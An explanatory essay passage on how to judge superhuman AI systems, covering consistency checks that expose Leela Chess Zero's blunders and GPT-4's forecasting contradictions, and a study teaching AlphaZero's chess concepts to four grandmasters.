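A model can be far better than any person at chess and still make errors that a beginner could detect without knowing who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, one such model, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Turning the board around doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues gave Leela 200,000 such positions in different orientations. In 0.09% of them, or about 180, its ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.5, so at least one of those ratings must have been wrong by more than 0.25.

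In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, it put the chance at zero. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

These failures were rare, and letting Leela search eight times as much reduced their number by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Looking specifically for contradictions could uncover up to nine times more large ones than testing positions at random.

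Consistency checks therefore put a lower limit on how often a model is wrong. They don't measure how much it knows. A failed check also doesn't show that people would do better, since Leela would still beat the beginner who spotted its mistake.

Passing is even weaker evidence. A forecaster who answers "50%" to every question never contradicts itself when someone rephrases a question or asks for the chance that the event won't happen. It also satisfies Bayes' rule, which links the chance of *A* given *B* to the chance of *B* given *A*:

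*P*(*A* | *B*) *P*(*B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) *P*(*A*).

With 50% for everything, both sides equal 0.25, although the forecaster knows nothing.

Developers could also train a model to pass the checks they know about without making it more consistent elsewhere. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's forecasts for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%. That fell to 2.9% when the researchers told it to consider both questions together. It failed the Bayes' rule check by a similar margin on 59% of questions before this change and 69% after it, which the researchers don't consider a significant difference. GPT-4 was a poor forecaster by current standards, so these rates don't apply to the systems that now match professionals, but those systems could still improve only on the known checks.

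### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

Contradictions can only count against a model, but teaching can provide evidence in its favor. If specialists learn something from a model and then do better on a test graded independently of it, the model must have contained something useful that they lacked or weren't using.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach four chess grandmasters in this way. AlphaZero had learned chess, like Go, without seeing any human games, so it couldn't have copied its ideas from human players. Its ideas weren't necessarily new, though, because it could have rediscovered what people already knew. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many familiar human concepts in its internal calculations.

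Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero by comparing its calculations for the line of play it preferred with those for worse alternatives. They searched its internal numbers for directions that separated the two, and treated each one as a possible concept.

They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checking whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They tested whether it was new by comparing it with patterns in AlphaZero's calculations about its own games and about human games, and kept it if the patterns from AlphaZero's games explained it better.

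The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but these percentages come from small numbers of puzzles. They are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. Some of that improvement could be luck or practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. A comparison group that studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts would have helped to rule this out.

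The test also graded the grandmasters against the moves that AlphaZero, their teacher, would play, so they may have learned to match its moves without becoming better at chess. This is less worrying than it would be with an untested system, because AlphaZero's moves are usually good. But Leela's blunders show that even a program this strong can choose badly in a particular position. Counting the players' wins afterwards would have been a better test, though it would have needed many more games.

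Still, the study is some evidence that AlphaZero contained ideas that top players weren't using and could learn. It can't show how many more there are, because the filter for teachable concepts discards anything the weaker version of AlphaZero failed to learn, and some of that may be new and correct. People's inability to learn an idea from a system isn't evidence that the system is wrong.

Teaching is harder to interpret when a language model does it, because its training text includes so much human writing. If a virologist learned a better technique from a chatbot, the technique might have come from another virologist's forgotten thesis. The virologist would then have learned something new, but the model wouldn't have gone beyond what people had already written.

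Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because specialists can search the literature for earlier versions of an argument and a computer can check any proofs they build from it. If mathematicians use the counting method from GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture to solve a different open problem, their success won't depend on Astra's or anyone else's opinion of the answer.
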